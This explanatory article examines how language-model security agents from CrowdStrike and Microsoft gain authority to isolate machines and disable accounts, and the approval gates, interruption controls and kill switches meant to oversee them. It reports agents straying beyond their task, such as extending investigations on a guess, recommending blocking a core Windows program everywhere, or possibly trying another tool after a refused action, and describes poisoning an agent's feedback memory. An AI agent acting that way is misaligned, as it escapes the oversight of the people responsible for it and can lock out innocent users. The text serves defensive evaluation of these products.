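# Language-model agents with authority to contain threats in security operations, 2024 to 2026

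## What does it mean to give a language-model agent containment authority?

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Some of its tools are now agents, in which a language model chooses the next steps and calls other programs to carry them out. The first language-model products for SOCs advised analysts, but newer ones can isolate a computer, disable an account, end a session or block an address during an attack. Responders call these actions containment because they limit the attack without yet removing the attacker or repairing the damage. An agent has containment authority when it may execute these actions as well as recommend them.

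### The tools of a security operations centre

Work in a security operations center (SOC) starts with alerts, which are automatic notices that something may be wrong, such as a sign-in from an unexpected country or a spreadsheet that starts a command shell. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. The paper gives the share of false alarms as up to 80% in one place and up to 99% in another. Triage is the first judgement of whether the threat behind an alert is real and how urgent it is. It ends in a verdict of malicious or benign, often with a confidence score.

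Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each computer that records activity and can isolate the machine. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software connects EDR to firewalls, identity systems and ticketing, and runs playbooks across them. A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that runs when set conditions hold. Palo Alto Networks publishes a playbook for isolating a computer, *Microsoft Defender For Endpoint*, which takes a device ID, a hostname or a network address, and a choice between full and selective isolation, with full as the default. The inputs don't include a judgement about whether an attacker controls the computer, which has already come from whatever started the playbook.

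Many organisations cannot staff a SOC around the clock, so they buy managed detection and response (MDR), in which an outside provider monitors their systems and responds to threats for them. Expel, one such provider, documents how its software disables a customer's account. The software checks that the account exists and is enabled, disables it, revokes its sign-in sessions and invalidates its refresh tokens, which let a session renew itself. An MDR customer has therefore given containment authority to an outside provider before any agent is involved.

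### What containment does to a person or a machine

The definitions below come from Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, its list of remediation actions for accounts, and its overview of automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender products that contains attacks without waiting for a person. Other vendors sell most of the same actions under slightly different names.

| Action | What it does | What the person or machine experiences |
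|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | Cuts the computer's network connections, except to the security service | The computer runs but has no network, and Windows shows a notice. Isolating a Hyper-V server also cuts off every virtual machine on it |
| Contain a device | Makes other protected computers refuse traffic to and from it | A machine without security software can no longer reach its protected neighbours |
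| Restrict applications | Allows only programs that carry a Microsoft-issued signature to run | Other software stops working, and the user sees a message |
| Disable an account | Blocks sign-in until someone re-enables the account | The person loses access to mail, files and network resources; the data stays |
| Contain a user | Blocks use of the account on protected computers, but leaves it enabled in the directory | Some connections fail while others keep working |
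| Revoke sessions | Ends existing sign-ins | The person has to sign in again, and so does the attacker |
| Force a password change | Requires a new password at the next sign-in | The stolen password stops working |
| Block an address | Stops traffic to or from it | Anyone with a legitimate use for the address loses it too |

Microsoft says that a customer's security team can undo every action that attack disruption takes. But after an administrator re-enables an account, SharePoint Online and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange Online takes 35 to 40, according to Microsoft's page on continuous access evaluation. An employee whose account is disabled by mistake can therefore be without email for more than half an hour, even if someone notices the mistake at once.

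### A stolen session

An invented case makes the differences between agents easier to see. At 18:20 on a Thursday, an accounts clerk at a manufacturing firm follows a link in an email and signs in to what looks like Microsoft 365. The page relays her password and second factor to the real site and copies the session cookie that comes back, which is the browser's proof of a completed sign-in. At 18:31 the attacker loads the cookie into a browser in another country and opens her mailbox without being asked for a password. Two minutes later the firm's identity system raises an "impossible traveler" alert, because her account has appeared in two places too far apart for anyone to have traveled between them in that time.

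How fast anyone can end an attacker's access depends on the credentials behind the session. Applications hold an access token, which opens the mailbox and lasts one hour by default, and a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens and lasts 90 days in most cases, according to Microsoft's documentation. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that responders can revoke the refresh token but not the access token, which could leave the attacker with access for up to an hour. Continuous access evaluation can shorten that delay. It notifies Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams when an administrator disables the account or revokes its sessions, and they then refuse the access token even if it has not expired. Microsoft aims for this to happen in near real time but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. Access to applications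 that don't support continuous access evaluation can last longer, because Entra ID, the identity service behind Microsoft 365, cannot directly end a session that an application issued itself, according to Microsoft's instructions for revoking access.

The right response here is to disable the clerk's account and revoke her sessions. The requests that do this, and the wait of up to 15 minutes afterwards, are the same whoever sends the requests. Products differ in how the firm comes to send them.

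### Four arrangements

Mohsin and colleagues grade autonomy in a SOC on five levels, from manual to fully autonomous, and match each level to a degree of human oversight. For containment, it is more useful to ask narrower questions about who decides, who executes, and how the time is spent. The answers distinguish four arrangements, in which the agent recommends an action, stages an action for a person to release, returns a verdict that triggers a fixed playbook, or selects and calls the containment tool itself.

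Suppose the agent takes three minutes to pull the sign-in logs and mailbox activity, and at 18:36 concludes that someone has stolen the session. Suppose also that the firm's only analyst on shift is busy with another incident until 19:00.

An agent that can only make recommendations writes up its evidence and advises disabling the account. The analyst reads this at 19:00, checks a log or two, opens the clerk's page in the Defender portal, and selects the two actions. The analyst makes the decision, and Entra ID carries it out after checking that the analyst's role permits it. Nearly all the delay comes from the 24 minutes the finished investigation spends in the queue before the analyst reads it.

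*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) compared response plans drafted by language models from two providers with those analysts had written for the same 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. A verifier, ordinary code with the organisation's policy written into it, then checked the drafts and removed 466 actions that required approval and broke the policy. The drafts still covered as many of the analysts' own tasks as before. The models' plans were only drafts, but an agent with working tools would have carried out a containment step that skipped its approval, for example by locking an account.

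With a staged action, the agent fills in the request and leaves it at an approval gate. The analyst arrives at 19:00, sees "disable account, revoke sessions" with the evidence underneath, and accepts. This saves a few minutes of clicking but doesn't shorten the queue. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads the AI practice at the firm Dariel, told IT-Online that a team can automate its whole investigation and still have "the response sitting with one person waiting to approve it". The analyst formally makes the decision, but the agent has some influence over it because it chose which action to propose. At the end of a long shift, she is more likely to judge that one proposal than to think the incident through from the beginning.

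There is no queue when a verdict can start a playbook. Some months earlier, the firm wrote a rule to disable the account and revoke its sessions if the agent returns "malicious" with a confidence of at least 90%. At 18:36 the agent records "malicious, 94%", and the playbook runs within seconds. Even if the changes propagate slowly, the attacker has lost access to the mailbox by about 18:51, and the analyst finds out at 19:00.

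In this design, the model has effective authority to disable accounts, because the rule is the same for every alert and only the model's verdict determines whether an employee loses her account. No person decides each case. A vendor can still truthfully say that the model never touches an account, since deterministic code written by a person sends the requests. With an older rule, such as one that disables any account seen in two distant countries within an hour, a person can predict the result from the rule and the log, but they can't do so when the rule depends on the model's verdict. A review of permissions will miss this authority, because the agent's own account may hold only the right to write a verdict into an incident record, while the playbook's account holds the right to disable users.

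The playbook limits the agent only by fixing its action scope, the set of actions it may take and the systems on which it may take them. If the playbook allows the agent's verdict only to disable an account, even a wrong verdict cannot shut down a server.

Microsoft's account of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, gives separate times for the decision to isolate a computer and the isolation itself. Defender detected malicious activity on the computer at 09:23:20, decided to isolate it at 09:25:02, started the isolation playbook at 09:25:16 and finished at 09:25:28. Reaching the decision took 102 of the 128 seconds. The account is the vendor's own, and the decision came from Defender's attack disruption feature, which correlates signals, rather than from a language-model agent. But the same division between deciding and executing applies to such agents. The playbook carried out a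 step that an analyst would otherwise have triggered by hand, and any mistake in choosing the target would have been made before the playbook started.

The rarer real attacks are, the more accurate the model's verdicts must be. At the higher false-alarm figure, about 45 of the 4,484 daily alerts are real threats and 4,439 are harmless events. A model that catches every threat and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events would contain 45 attackers and 44 innocent users or machines each day. Microsoft claims at least 99% precision for attack disruption's containment actions, meaning that at least 99 in 100 hit a real threat. To match that on these numbers, the model could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 10,000. The comparison is rough because attack disruption judges whole incidents, not single alerts, but it shows that readers can learn little from a vendor's "accuracy" figure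 until they know what the vendor divided by what.

Finally, the agent may be able to use the containment tools itself. At 18:36 it might disable the account and revoke the sessions, as the playbook would. It might instead revoke the sessions but leave the account enabled, because the calendar shows that the clerk runs payroll that evening. Or it might find the attacker's address in two colleagues' sign-in logs and lock them out as well. The model decides whether to act, on whom and how. Entra ID carries out the action under the agent's identity, which is the account and permissions the firm has set up for it. This secures the mailbox no faster than the playbook would. The firm gets a response that fits the case, but can't know in advance what it will be.

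*AgentSOC* (2026) describes a research prototype of this kind, which ranks possible responses by risk and can complete the cycle from alert to action without an analyst. The paper contrasts the prototype with playbook automation and with assistants that keep an analyst in the loop, but states that ranking actions by risk does not remove the need for human approval. Slankamenac says a prompt telling the agent not to disable a privileged account will probably work, but if the matter is serious, the agent should not have permission to disable one without a built-in approval step.

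Practitioners disagree about whether automated systems should act without human approval. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of SOC staff, one participant called automated response actions too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous and said of a wrongly locked account that "it's not a big deal, the admin can unlock it the next day". Both can be right about their own employer. A day's lockout is a nuisance to most office staff, but if it happens to a clerk during a payroll run, people do not get paid. The dispute is more about the harm a wrong action would cause than about the quality of the model. A later section explains how a team can settle it for each type of action.

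### From automatic blocking to agents that act

Rule-based and classifier-based tools contained threats automatically before language models did. Firewalls blocked traffic, SOAR software ran playbooks, and Microsoft had attack disruption. Slankamenac describes generative AI as adding the ability to read context, combine evidence from different sources and choose between possible actions.

Microsoft's software could already respond automatically to the clerk's case in 2023. *Automatically disrupt adversary-in-the-middle (AiTM) attacks with XDR* (eyalh, 2023), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, announced that attack disruption would now recognise a relayed sign-in page, disable the victim's account and revoke the stolen cookie. The distinction between older automation and language-model agents is not entirely clear, since Microsoft now lists small language models among the components of attack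 disruption, alongside decision trees and graph models. Microsoft has also given two dates for the feature's introduction, 2022 in the 2023 post and 2023 in a later announcement.

Most language-model products in 2024 were assistants that answered questions. An analyst asked for a summary or a search query and did the rest by hand. Hector Peña of Apex Fintech Solutions told Google that its Gemini model wrote text-matching patterns in seconds, a task that used to take his analysts 30 minutes to an hour.

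Triage agents followed in 2025. In March, Microsoft introduced a set of agents for its Security Copilot product. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Adds AI Agents to Security Copilot* describes them as sorting alerts, setting priorities and recommending fixes. One of them handles phishing emails that employees report. According to Microsoft's November announcements (Microsoft, 2025), it resolves false positives itself and escalates only the malicious cases. Closing alerts is also a form of authority, though a less visible one, because if an agent wrongly closes an alert as benign, no one contains the threat and the attacker carries on.

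In late 2025 and 2026, vendors turned to configurable execution, in which the customer chooses which actions an agent such as CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI may carry out and which must wait for a person.

### Three grades of evidence

A sentence such as "the agent isolates the endpoint" can describe a planned feature, a setting in the product or an action the agent has taken. These claims differ in strength, and the difference matters more for these products than for most software.

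A capability is *announced* when a vendor has said that it exists or will exist. In *The dawn of agentic AI in security operations*, published in April 2025, Chakravarty and Ganti (2025) expected Google's alert triage agent to reach selected customers within weeks. They also described a response agent that would isolate endpoints, but only to illustrate where Google wanted to go. Both are announcements, and neither establishes that a customer could use an agent to contain a threat that spring.

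It is *documented as available* when the vendor's instructions tell a customer how to turn it on, with whatever label the vendor attaches, such as "preview" for a feature it has not fully released. Documentation can be more exact than announcements. Microsoft's configuration page for attack disruption lets an administrator set an automation level for each group of devices, and says that the "Semi" level still lets attack disruption act without manual approval. A team that chose "Semi" because of its name would have granted more authority than it meant to. Documentation does not show which setting a given customer chose.

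A capability is *reported in use* when an organisation running the product says it has switched the capability on. Customers' comments under the 2023 blog post show that this can lag behind the other two grades. One customer asked how to check whether automatic response was enabled for his organisation. Another wrote that the account disablement described in the post did not seem to be happening. The comments are anonymous and cover only two installations, and the second problem may have had a local cause, but no announcement or manual would have revealed what these customers described.

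Some reports of use are also stronger evidence than others. In a case study that Microsoft wrote and published, the named chief information officer of QNET's parent company confirms that Defender isolated a computer during an incident. A source in the interview study has less commercial interest in such claims. He is the security chief of an international enterprise with more than 150,000 employees, and he said that the company had deployed a language-model application on "impossible traveler" alerts like the clerk's. However, he is anonymous, and he described using the application for triage, not containment.

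## What can CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI execute, and who must approve it?

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security platform whose EDR sensor runs on each of a customer's computers. It calls Falcon's language-model features Charlotte AI. By default, Charlotte AI takes no containment action. A customer can change that by connecting the model's verdict to a containment step in a workflow, or by giving a custom agent a containment tool. Either way, the customer decides whether a person must approve the action first.

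*Charlotte AI*, a 2025 CrowdStrike data sheet, uses "bounded autonomy" to mean that users define what gets automated, when, and under what conditions. The term applies whether a customer requires approval for every containment or for none, so the only way to find out what an agent may do is to check that customer's settings.

### From triage verdicts to staged responses

CrowdStrike added Detection Triage to Charlotte AI in February 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2025). For each new alert from a computer, the feature returns a priority, a verdict and a recommended response. CrowdStrike wrote in the same post that analysts could use Falcon Fusion, its SOAR software, to contain a system automatically, guided by that output. From early 2025, customers could therefore let the model's verdict trigger a computer's isolation, even though the model only made recommendations.

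In April, CrowdStrike (2025) announced Agentic Response and Agentic Workflows. Agentic Response generates the questions an experienced analyst would ask about an incident, such as how the attacker moved between machines, and answers them. It doesn't contain threats. Agentic Workflows put a language model inside a Fusion playbook. The customer chooses a model, writes its instructions, names the data it should use and sets the format of its answer. Later steps in the playbook can use that answer.

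In CrowdStrike's example, a workflow takes a triage result, determines whether company policy calls for containing the device, and drafts separate messages for executives, the SOC and customers. Applying policy requires more of a model than judging whether an alert is real. In an older playbook, a person would have turned the policy into conditions, such as allowing the playbook to isolate laptops but never servers. A model that applies the policy itself can handle cases nobody wrote a condition for, but it can also misread the policy. CrowdStrike does not describe the isolation itself, which would be a further step in the playbook.

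In September 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) launched seven prebuilt agents and presented AgentWorks, a workspace where customers build their own agents by describing them in ordinary language. The 2025 data sheet still marks AgentWorks as "coming soon". By March 2026, according to CrowdStrike's *How Charlotte AI AgentWorks Fuels Security's Agentic Ecosystem* (2026), partners including Accenture and Deloitte were building agents with it. CrowdStrike also introduced Charlotte Agentic SOAR in November 2025. It builds on Fusion and runs CrowdStrike's agents, customers' own agents and other companies' agents in the same workflows.

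In September 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced coordinated investigations, in which several agents examine computers, identities, cloud services and the network at the same time and share what they find. The agents agree on one verdict and attach "staged response actions". For the accounts clerk with the stolen session, one agent might read her sign-in logs while another checks her laptop, and the analyst would then find a response already prepared. On 4 November, CrowdStrike (2026) said these investigations were generally available. That announcement describes the verdict and its reasoning but doesn't mention the staged actions, so the evidence that customers can use them is weaker.

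### What Charlotte AI does before anyone configures it

According to CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, the main product page, Charlotte AI takes no automated response action by default, and its prebuilt agents produce only information, summaries and recommendations. Anything that affects the customer's environment requires "explicit configuration and approval by an authorized member of the security team". Customers can also set actions to execute autonomously, according to the same page. In those cases the approval can only refer to the configuration, so someone may approve a containment rule once, months before it locks an employee out.

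CrowdStrike's catalogue of prebuilt agents, *Unleash mission-ready agents*, is mostly consistent with this default. The agents' jobs include sorting alerts, analysing malware and translating search queries, and none of the descriptions mentions isolating a computer or disabling an account. The Recon Agents may be an exception, because CrowdStrike says they act on external risk but doesn't specify what they do. Another agent turns a written request into an automated workflow. Users should check that workflow for containment steps before switching it on.

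CrowdStrike is less consistent about closing alerts. In its launch text, as it appeared in Express Computer's *CrowdStrike launches agentic AI w/ 98% accuracy, 40+ hours saved weekly*, the company says Detection Triage closes low-risk alerts. On its product page, it says security teams decide whether to close, escalate or route an alert, using their own criteria and playbooks.

### Granting authority through a workflow

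A customer building a workflow in Agentic SOAR defines its trigger, the data and rules it uses, the agents it calls and the actions that follow. The customer also sets each workflow's level of autonomy, which ranges from human approval to fully autonomous execution, according to CrowdStrike's *Orchestrate the agentic security workforce*.

In *Initial Experiences with CrowdStrike Agents in AgentWorks*, Yovanovich, a practitioner, describes building a triage agent for a group of linked customer environments, apparently in the summer of 2026. An alert starts a workflow that passes it to the agent. The agent returns separate fields, including a verdict and a confidence score, which the workflow checks to determine the next step. For one unwanted browser, the agent returned "True Positive" with a confidence of 95. Yovanovich used such results to close or escalate tickets, but the same check could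 lead to the Fusion step that contains a system.

Yovanovich advises against letting an agent close or change anything itself. If the workflow acts instead, the team can see exactly why and can turn on automation for one environment at a time. However, this does not protect against a wrong verdict. In one test, malware had run its commands through cmd.exe, a standard program on every Windows computer. The more expensive runs recognised the program and warned against blocking it. A cheaper run treated eight machines that were running it normally as evidence of an attack campaign, and recommended blocking it everywhere. A workflow that carried out that recommendation would have broken every machine in the environment. Yovanovich attributes the difference between the runs to their budgets.

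Changes to an agent may also fail to reach the workflows that use it. Yovanovich found that after a change to an agent's input or output fields, existing workflows kept running the old version, with its old instructions and tools. Later edits never reached them, and the interface did not show this. To confirm it, Yovanovich told the agent to include a marker phrase in its output, and the phrase appeared in a new workflow but not in the old one.

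If that agent's verdicts triggered containment, a team could correct its instructions after a wrongful isolation, and the old version could still repeat the mistake. Building a new workflow after the change avoids this problem, which Yovanovich says may be documented behaviour rather than a bug.

### Granting authority to a custom agent

Customers can give a custom agent direct access to the containment tool. In AgentWorks, the customer describes the agent's task, chooses a model, supplies reference files and specifies the output. The customer then selects the tools the agent may use, sets the conditions that start it, and chooses which actions run automatically and which need a person's approval. The tools can include other companies' products, according to CrowdStrike's *Build your AI security workforce*.

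Yovanovich could attach almost 80 tools to an agent but found that a long list made it more likely to stray from its task. In the worst run, the agent had 13 tools, used nearly all of them, and kept searching after it had correctly identified the malicious command. In another, it extended the investigation to two neighbouring machines on a guess. When the tools only read data, such detours waste time and credits, the units CrowdStrike uses to charge for Charlotte AI. An agent that can isolate computers could isolate machines on a similar guess.

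CrowdStrike says little publicly about which containment tools are available. Its 2025 posts mention containing a system or a device. For accounts, it refers more vaguely to connectors that drive action across identity, cloud and network products. Its developer reference, *AgentWorks*, explains how to run and monitor agents but does not list containment actions.

The attacker is using the clerk's session on a different computer, so isolating her laptop would not cut off access to her mailbox. Before relying on Charlotte AI in a case like hers, the firm would need to confirm that its workflow or agent can disable an account and revoke sessions.

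### The Action Request gate

CrowdStrike already offered approval steps in workflows. In November 2026, it announced that an approval gate on an agent's individual tool calls was available that day.

Suppose the manufacturing firm has built an agent with a tool that disables accounts, and the tool counts as sensitive. At 18:36 the agent concludes that someone has stolen the clerk's session and calls the tool, but it pauses before the tool runs and raises an Action Request. When the analyst is free at 19:00, she can approve the request or reject it with a documented reason. Before deciding, she can open the agent's full trace, the record of its steps, to see how it reached its conclusion. While the request waits, the attacker has access to the mailbox for 24 minutes, just as with a staged action.

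The developer reference separately describes an interface through which outside programs can start AgentWorks agents and follow their progress. When a run pauses for approval, it has the status "waiting_for_tool_approval", which the outside program can read, but the program cannot grant the approval. This restriction is useful because otherwise one agent could start another through the interface and approve its actions.

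CrowdStrike doesn't define "sensitive" in the November release, and the developer reference has no list of sensitive tools. Neither document explains who may approve a request, whether it expires if nobody answers, or what the agent does after a rejection. If the analyst refuses to let the agent disable the clerk's account because payroll is running, an agent that can also block addresses might try that next. The analyst's refusal won't stop it unless the blocking tool also requires approval. A firm can test this before giving the agent access to real accounts.

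### Interrupting an agent and reviewing what it did

In the same release, CrowdStrike separated the controls customers could use from those it still planned. The "Q4" dates don't include a year. CrowdStrike's financial year starts in February, so the first quarter of financial year 2028 runs from February to April 2027.

| Control | What it does | Status on 4 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action Request | Pauses an agent when it calls a sensitive tool | Available |
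| Agent interruption | Lets an analyst pause or stop a running agent | Available |
| Agent and workflow approvals | Extend approval gates to whole agents, apps and workflows | Planned for "Q4" |
| Credit visibility and control | Shows spending in real time and lets an administrator halt it during a run | Planned for "Q4" |
| Policy-drift guardrails | Check agents' interactions for unauthorised tool calls and data access | Planned for the first quarter of financial year 2028 |

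Interrupting an agent can prevent its next action, but CrowdStrike doesn't say it reverses actions already taken. It may also come too late. In a test run that Yovanovich capped at half a credit, the agent used a full credit before the platform stopped it, because it had called several tools at once and the platform had not yet counted their usage. Rounding may explain part of the overshoot. But if an agent can make several containment calls at once, an analyst who tries to stop it may be too late to prevent any of them.

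CrowdStrike says that Charlotte AI is limited to the access rights of the person making a request, and that role-based controls keep each custom agent within its authorised scope. The company doesn't explain on its product page whose permissions apply when an alert starts the agent and nobody is logged in. The agent might have its own identity, or it might use the rights of whoever built the workflow. Yovanovich noticed that CrowdStrike's credit dashboard didn't attribute spending by workflow-started agents to any user. That concerns billing, not access, but a customer should check what name appears in the log when a workflow isolates a computer.

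Each run's trace includes the model calls, the agent's steps and the content of requests and responses. Users can search traces from the last 90 days in the developer interface, so a team that may need to explain a containment later should keep its own copy. CrowdStrike also offers version history for agents and lets users restore an earlier version, but this doesn't reconnect a computer the agent isolated. In Yovanovich's test, reverting a change to the output fields did not reach the workflows stuck on the old version.

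### What "over 98%" accuracy measures

CrowdStrike advertises "over 98%" decision accuracy for Detection Triage. A footnote on the product page defines this figure as how often Charlotte AI's triage decisions match those of analysts at Falcon Complete, CrowdStrike's own managed detection and response (MDR) service. CrowdStrike's February 2025 post used a more exact term, "agreement rate".

If the model and the analysts make the same mistake, the decision counts as correct. CrowdStrike worked with Falcon Complete to train Charlotte AI on millions of real triage decisions, so the model may well have learned the team's errors too. Analysts at another company might judge the same alerts differently, especially if they know that their own IT department installed the suspicious program.

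The figure also combines missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose 99% of alerts are harmless, the higher of the two estimates cited earlier. A program that called every alert harmless would agree with perfect analysts 99% of the time and never catch an attacker. Charlotte AI clearly does more than that, and Falcon's alerts may include a larger share of real threats. But a customer can't use the agreement figure alone to estimate how many wrongful containments to expect. A later section covers that calculation.

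Even full agreement on triage wouldn't determine how to respond. An analyst and a model can both classify an alert as malicious when only the analyst knows that isolating the server would stop a production line.

CrowdStrike still compares its agents with people. BizTech (2026) quotes Austin Murphy, a vice president at Falcon Complete, on having an analyst and an agent work the same detection in parallel. One reason is that the company would run out of human decisions to train on if people stopped doing the work. According to eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike FalCon 2026* (2026), CrowdStrike handles more than 100,000 alerts a week and also checks samples of the agents' decisions against senior analysts' judgement. At 98% agreement, that many alerts would produce about 2,000 disagreements a week.

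Those disagreements may include some of the most dangerous cases. Michael Sentonas, CrowdStrike's president, says in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike touts agentic SOC to tackle security woes* that AI models may not yet be good enough for complex attacks in which adversaries change tactics. An average over past, mostly routine alerts could stay above 98% even if the model handled such attacks badly.

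### The AI Kill Switch

On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike announced the AI Kill Switch, which contains AI agents themselves. It is part of Falcon Guardian, which monitors the agents a company's employees and departments run, such as coding assistants. If an agent starts taking unauthorised actions, an administrator can trigger the switch. Falcon then stops the agent, prevents it from restarting on the chosen computers and cuts off its access to the company network. The audit trail records each use. Analysts can also use the interruption control on agents built on Charlotte AI or AgentWorks.

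PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Only 11% said their organisations automatically block an agent that steps outside its job, while 38% said they wait for a person to approve the action and 24% said they only log it.

In its release of 4 November, CrowdStrike wrote that a verdict on a misbehaving agent arrives in seconds and that the Kill Switch "terminates the agent immediately". But it had written the day before that an administrator has to act between the verdict and the termination. If no administrator is available, the agent keeps running. Agent Insider Threat Detection, the feature that would spot the abnormal behaviour and start the investigation, was still listed for "Q4".

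CrowdStrike (2026) said that at launch the Kill Switch would stop agents only at the AI Gateway, a central point through which a company routes its AI traffic, and would "soon" also stop them on the computers where they run. CrowdStrike argues in the same release that tools which watch only the network cannot detect an agent running a model locally. Until the Kill Switch works on those computers, it may have the same weakness.

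## What may Microsoft's security agents change without a person?

Microsoft has released two sets of agents for security teams. The Security Copilot agents, announced in March 2025, sort alerts and draft fixes, but on their own they change little except the record of an incident. Perception, generally available since November 2026, can contain threats. Microsoft says people approve Perception's "high-impact" actions, but the product page doesn't specify which actions those are.

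### The six agents of March 2025

Microsoft announced that its six Security Copilot agents would handle high-volume work autonomously, with security teams "fully in control". According to Microsoft's FAQ for the preview, three of the agents triage alerts about emails that employees report as phishing, sensitive data leaving the organisation, and insiders who may be misusing their access. These agents gather more information about an alert and can close it.

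The other three prepare work for people. One sends a weekly threat briefing, and another drafts changes to the policies that govern sign-ins. The Vulnerability Remediation Agent puts together a group of patches for the customer's environment but, despite its name, doesn't apply them. Microsoft described its output in a companion post as recommendations and guided remediation.

According to the FAQ, none of the six agents takes an action that can't be undone. Microsoft gives the example of changing an alert's status, which an analyst can easily reverse. However, reopening an alert doesn't recover the time an attacker gained while it was closed.

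### What the triage agent can write

Microsoft has since extended the phishing agent to other alerts and renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent. According to Microsoft's documentation, it is generally available for emails that users report. In preview, it also handles more than 50 types of cloud alert and three types of identity alert.

When a supported alert appears, the agent assigns the alert to itself, adds an "Agent" tag to the incident and examines the evidence. If it concludes that the alert is a false alarm, it classifies the alert as a false positive and resolves it. If it concludes that the threat is real, it classifies the alert as a true positive and leaves the incident open for an analyst. Either way, it adds an explanation to the incident.

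The permissions match this description. For reported emails, the agent needs to read security data and the messages themselves, and the only permission it needs to change anything is "Alerts (manage)". It needs even less for cloud and identity alerts. Microsoft doesn't ask customers to let the agent isolate a computer, disable an account or end a session.

Suppose a colleague of the accounts clerk receives the same phishing email and reports it at 18:25. If the agent correctly returns "true positive", the clerk's account and the attacker's copy of her session still work until an analyst responds at 19:00. If the agent wrongly returns "false positive", it resolves the alert, and the analyst may never look at it. The attacker still has the mailbox after either verdict, because the agent has only changed what the security team sees.

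The agent wouldn't examine the clerk's "impossible traveler" alert, because it supports only three identity alerts. These cover a password spray (trying a few common passwords on many accounts), an account compromised after a password spray, and an inbox rule of the kind that fraudsters create in stolen mailboxes. The agent would examine her account only if the attacker triggered one of those alerts, for example by creating a rule to hide replies. Defender's automatic attack disruption, which is separate from these agents, can disable her account without waiting for approval.

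A customer could still give the agent the indirect authority described earlier by writing a playbook that disables an account whenever a true-positive classification appears.

Automatic closing of alerts also predates the agent. Defender has a built-in rule that resolves alerts about reported emails, and customers have to switch it off because the agent doesn't triage resolved alerts. Graewer (2026) warns in *Security Copilot Agents in Defender XDR* that the agent will have an empty queue if a team misses this step. For a team that relied on the rule, the agent may increase scrutiny of reported emails, because it leaves open the reports it classifies as malicious.

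Graewer, a practitioner, also listed Microsoft's newer agents as of April 2026, including two in preview. According to Microsoft (2026), the Security Analyst Agent investigates in several steps to find serious risks. The Dynamic Threat Detection Agent looks for attacks that existing rules have missed and raises its own alerts. Microsoft had switched it on by default for eligible customers. Graewer did not describe either agent as containing threats, and he advised against planning production work around the Security Analyst Agent or the expanded triage agent yet.

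### Whose permissions the agent uses

A person with the Security Administrator role sets up the triage agent and gives it an identity. Microsoft recommends an Entra Agent ID, a type of identity it created for AI agents. The other option is to connect an existing user account, which gives the agent all of that account's permissions.

For this reason, using a person's account would be a poor choice. Microsoft advises customers to create a dedicated account with a recognisable name and only the permissions the agent needs. Those permissions have to be permanent because the agent works in the background for long periods. Its account therefore can't use Privileged Identity Management, which many organisations use to give administrators powerful rights for only an hour or two at a time. If the account's authentication expires, the agent stops.

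For an Agent ID, the setup wizard lists the organisation's existing roles that include the necessary permissions. These roles may also include many other permissions. For example, an administrator who picks a role written for senior analysts could give the agent's identity the right to disable accounts, which its triage job doesn't require. The administrator can avoid this by having the wizard create a new role with only the required permissions.

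Microsoft also tells customers that the people who supervise the agent should have at least the same permissions as the agent. An analyst who can't open the reported email, for example, can't check whether the agent read it correctly. Defender shows the agent's decisions as a decision tree, and Microsoft also records them in its audit logs.

### How feedback changes later verdicts

Analysts can teach the agent about their organisation, but only for reported emails. An analyst who disagrees with a verdict changes the classification and explains why in ordinary language. By default, this only creates a record. If the analyst chooses to teach the agent with it, the agent turns the explanation into a lesson, which the analyst can read before saving. Defender checks that the lesson is relevant and doesn't conflict with an earlier one. When a similar email arrives, the agent uses the lesson as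 supporting evidence for its verdict.

The preview in 2025 had fewer of these checks. In its FAQ at the time, Microsoft warned that the agent didn't show how it had interpreted feedback and that the interface didn't show conflicts. As an example of useful feedback, Microsoft described an analyst telling the agent that emails from hrtools.com come from the company's training vendor and that it shouldn't flag them unless the link leads to malware.

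In that example, even a reasonable lesson could lead the agent to miss an attack. Suppose an attacker takes over a mailbox at the training vendor and sends the clerk a link to a fake sign-in page like the one that fooled her. The page can steal her session without malware, and the lesson gives the agent a reason to classify the email as harmless. The agent might still notice the fake page, but the analyst's lesson makes that less likely.

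Microsoft's main protection is to let administrators decide who may give feedback, which makes it harder for an attacker or a careless employee to corrupt the agent's memory. A Security Administrator can also reject a lesson so that the agent stops using it. But the agent doesn't triage resolved alerts, so a person has to find and recheck those it closed because of the rejected lesson.

### Perception's agents and playbooks

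Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* introduced Project Perception on 27 July 2026, and a preview began inside Defender on 3 August. Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* describes a private preview for selected customers, while TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) and most other reports call it public. On 17 November, Microsoft announced at its Ignite conference that the product, by then called Microsoft Perception, was generally available.

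Perception's agents fall into three groups, named after the colours security teams use in their exercises. Red agents simulate attacks to find weaknesses, blue agents triage alerts and investigate, and green agents fix problems and strengthen defences. An orchestrator agent assigns each task to the right agent, and the agents share their findings through a common message system, according to Montenegro (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*.

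Microsoft's Perception playbooks are less fixed than the SOAR playbooks described earlier. A customer selects a playbook or describes an objective, and Perception coordinates agents to achieve it. An analyst can therefore predict less about what will happen from reading a Perception playbook than from reading a SOAR playbook. Each session records one piece of work, including the agents' activity and recommendations, people's approvals and any interventions.

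The agents act through what Microsoft calls actuators. *Project Perception*, the product page from the preview, defines an actuator as the mechanism that turns an agent's decision into "a real-world effect, not just a recommendation". By late November, the updated page listed two examples, containing a threat and hardening defences, but didn't specify which agents can use which actuators.

Business Standard listed the named agents and features after the November announcement.

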